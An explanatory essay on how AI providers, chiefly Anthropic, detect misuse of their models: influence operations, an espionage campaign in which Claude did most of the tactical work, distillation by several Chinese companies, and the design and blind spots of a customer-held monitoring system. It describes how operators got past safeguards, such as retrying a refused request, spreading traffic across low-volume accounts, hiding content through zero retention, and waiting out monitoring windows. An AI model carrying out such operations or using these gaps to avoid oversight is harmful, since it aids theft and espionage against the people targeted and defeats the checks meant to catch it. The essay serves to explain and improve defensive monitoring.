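The September report describes nine influence operations, in which people used Claude to produce covert political propaganda. Two came to light through outside tips. The research project All Eyes on Wagner pointed Anthropic to a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender in Kenya. Anthropic credits its "internal detections" with finding two more and its own investigations with finding the other five. It mostly doesn't reveal which signal started those investigations, which is understandable, since attackers can read the report too.

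Coverage of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 has a similar gap. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach* reports only that the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had roughly 30 targets and broke into a small number of them.

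Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at what Anthropic called "physically impossible request rates" (quoted by the blogger DSC, 2025). No human team could have kept up that pace, so the rate would have been a strong behavioural signal. It is less clear whether that signal raised the alarm.

According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic spent ten days after the first alert working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It then developed new classifiers to catch similar attacks. Evidence that investigators had pieced together from many sessions thus became training material for a detector that can act sooner on the next attack.

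Anthropic does not say in the September report what first alerted it to the operation against roughly 50 organisations. The operators were Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates. They stole student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others, and the group saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that each session could continue where the last one had stopped. Those notes may also have helped the defenders, because a monitor that keeps records across sessions could recognise the same target list when it reappeared.

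These cases are all successful detections, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Anthropic calls them notable and novel rather than typical misuse. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 has the same limitation. It counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted since February 2024, but nobody knows how many it missed.

Tips from outside could give a rough estimate of the share of operations a company detects. Suppose independent researchers identify 20 operations that used a service, and the company had already found five of them. If those 20 are a fair sample, the company's detection rate is about 25%. The sample would probably be skewed, because outsiders notice public propaganda much more easily than quiet theft. Even so, it would help if companies published how many of the accounts reported to them by outsiders were already banned.

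Anthropic admits to failures in the cases it found. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

### Detecting the copying of models

Distillation is especially hard to recognise from a single request. A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers mostly asks for help with code or reasoning problems, as millions of customers do. Defenders can recognise the campaign only after they link the accounts behind it.

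Anthropic attributes recent campaigns to seven Chinese companies. Its figures for four of them give a rough idea of how busy each account was:

| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
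| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals and assume that every account was active throughout. A limit on daily requests might catch Alibaba's accounts, but it would not catch Moonshot's, which averaged six requests a day, fewer than many people send in a morning. Moonshot's requests were also varied and realistic, since they came from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training.

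Anthropic uses metadata (information about a request other than its content) and irregular activity to find accounts that belong to a resale network. It then tries to attribute the traffic to one organisation so that it can act against all the accounts together. It uses separate classifiers to look for attempts to extract the model's abilities. Some requests also contain a signature. Alibaba's software, for example, inserted the same prompt into each request. When Anthropic suspects resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it.

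Bans alone had a limited effect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Making the answers less useful for training may work better. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is poorer training data than the full text, and Anthropic can do this without identifying anyone. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills after the safeguards hindered it, but then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's model.

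### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Connecting sessions requires records of them, but many businesses had zero data retention contracts with Anthropic. Under these contracts, the service checks each request as it arrives and doesn't store the prompt or the answer afterwards.

In April 2026 Anthropic completed an internal study of how different retention rules could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Two months later it began requiring 30 days of storage for its most capable models. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one works, and extortion or espionage may become visible only when a classifier can examine many requests together.

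Customers objected, as Anthropic had expected. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the company had written that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also created a practical problem for banks and law firms, many of which work under rules about who may see privileged or confidential material. They would have had to tell their own clients that another company was holding it.

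Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is the compromise. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and opened it as a public beta on 23 November 2026. It works roughly like this:

1. **Storage.** The service writes an encrypted record of each exchange to the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the keys and controls access.
2. **Analysis.** Automated software examines a moving window of recent traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists what it looks for, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords or keys. It can also flag an AI agent that goes beyond what its user wanted.
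3. **Safety Case.** If the software finds a pattern that worries it, it opens a file called a Safety Case. The file contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the reference numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers.
4. **Review.** The customer's security team examines the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*.

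Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff receive an alert and some metadata, but neither they nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself and the data never leaves its systems.

The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records are sealed, so the customer's own staff can't open them directly either. To investigate a case properly, a company would presumably need to keep its own ordinary logs and look up the reference numbers there.

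Sending the alert to the customer helps protect privacy, and the customer can also check facts that the AI provider can't. Suppose the thief from the retailer example steals the retailer's API key and uses it to plan further break-ins. Anthropic could find the requests suspicious, but only the retailer's security team can check whether the employee who owns the key was at work that night.

However, the arrangement depends on the customer being honest. If the customer's managers are misusing Claude, the alert goes to them. This is a realistic concern, since the covert platform that served life scientists in unsupported countries used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic limits the new system to eligible organisations and still learns that a case exists, so a customer who ignored serious alerts would not go entirely unnoticed.

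If a thief has keys from five companies and the software analyses each company's storage separately, each security team may receive only a fifth of the evidence, or no alert at all.

The length of the monitoring window also matters, because an attacker can wait between steps. Metz reports that the software scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic didn't disclose how much history each analysis covers when it announced the system. The article also noted that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

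The zero-retention arrangement also doesn't cover uploaded files or the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Customers pay for the storage and have to find staff to deal with the alerts. *Anthropic lanza EFS*, a report on the announcement by the technology site Diario TI, observed that how well the system detects abuse and avoids false positives would have to be judged once it was running at a larger scale. Anthropic has been open about the design, but a security team can't yet work out from it how many false cases to expect each week.

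### What monitoring costs users

A large bank can keep its records under its own keys, but individual users don't have that option. Anthropic already stored conversations from its Free, Pro and Max plans before the new rule, and zero retention isn't available on those plans. People who ask Claude about an illness or a divorce have to trust Anthropic with those conversations.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero-retention agreements. If its systems flag a conversation, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years. A mistaken flag therefore reduces the user's privacy somewhat even if nobody bans the account, because Anthropic may store a conversation it would otherwise have discarded, and keep it longer than almost any other.

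Providers can reasonably defend keeping and reviewing conversations. Staff can't open retained business conversations by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers can, usually after a flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Human review also protects users, because a person can clear someone the software wrongly flags. Without records, a provider would have to judge users one request at a time, or by crude signals such as the country of an IP address.

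Stored conversations can harm people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic investigated Moonshot and DeepSeek, it found company documents, working passwords and surveillance footage of a person whom a user was tracking in the traffic. The people who typed those requests thought they were using a Chinese model and had never agreed to send anything to Anthropic. A public report summarised some of what they sent.

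OpenAI already offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is testing a stricter option, private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its model processes them. This would protect users from curious employees and anyone who breaks into the company's records. It would also leave investigators much less evidence after an attack, unless automated monitoring can run inside the protected system.

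A wrongful ban can be hard to contest. Anthropic's *Safeguards* help pages include one on warnings and appeals, but an appeal works best when the user knows why they were flagged. Someone flagged for a prompt can explain it, but someone flagged for sharing a network address with a fraud ring may not know the ring exists. The company has good reason not to tell them, because a real fraudster would learn which address to change. Identity checks give honest users a way to clear themselves, if they have suitable documents and are willing to hand them over.

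Reports to the police are the most serious consequence. US law requires companies to report child abuse images that they find, but in other cases they have to use their judgement. Anthropic allows an exception to its normal policy on government requests for user information if it believes that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm. The Florida arrest and the shooting in British Columbia show how badly a mistake in either direction can turn out. A reviewer can check a hash match by comparing the picture with a known one, but has nothing so definite to check in a diary entry or a conversation about guns, and may have only minutes to decide.
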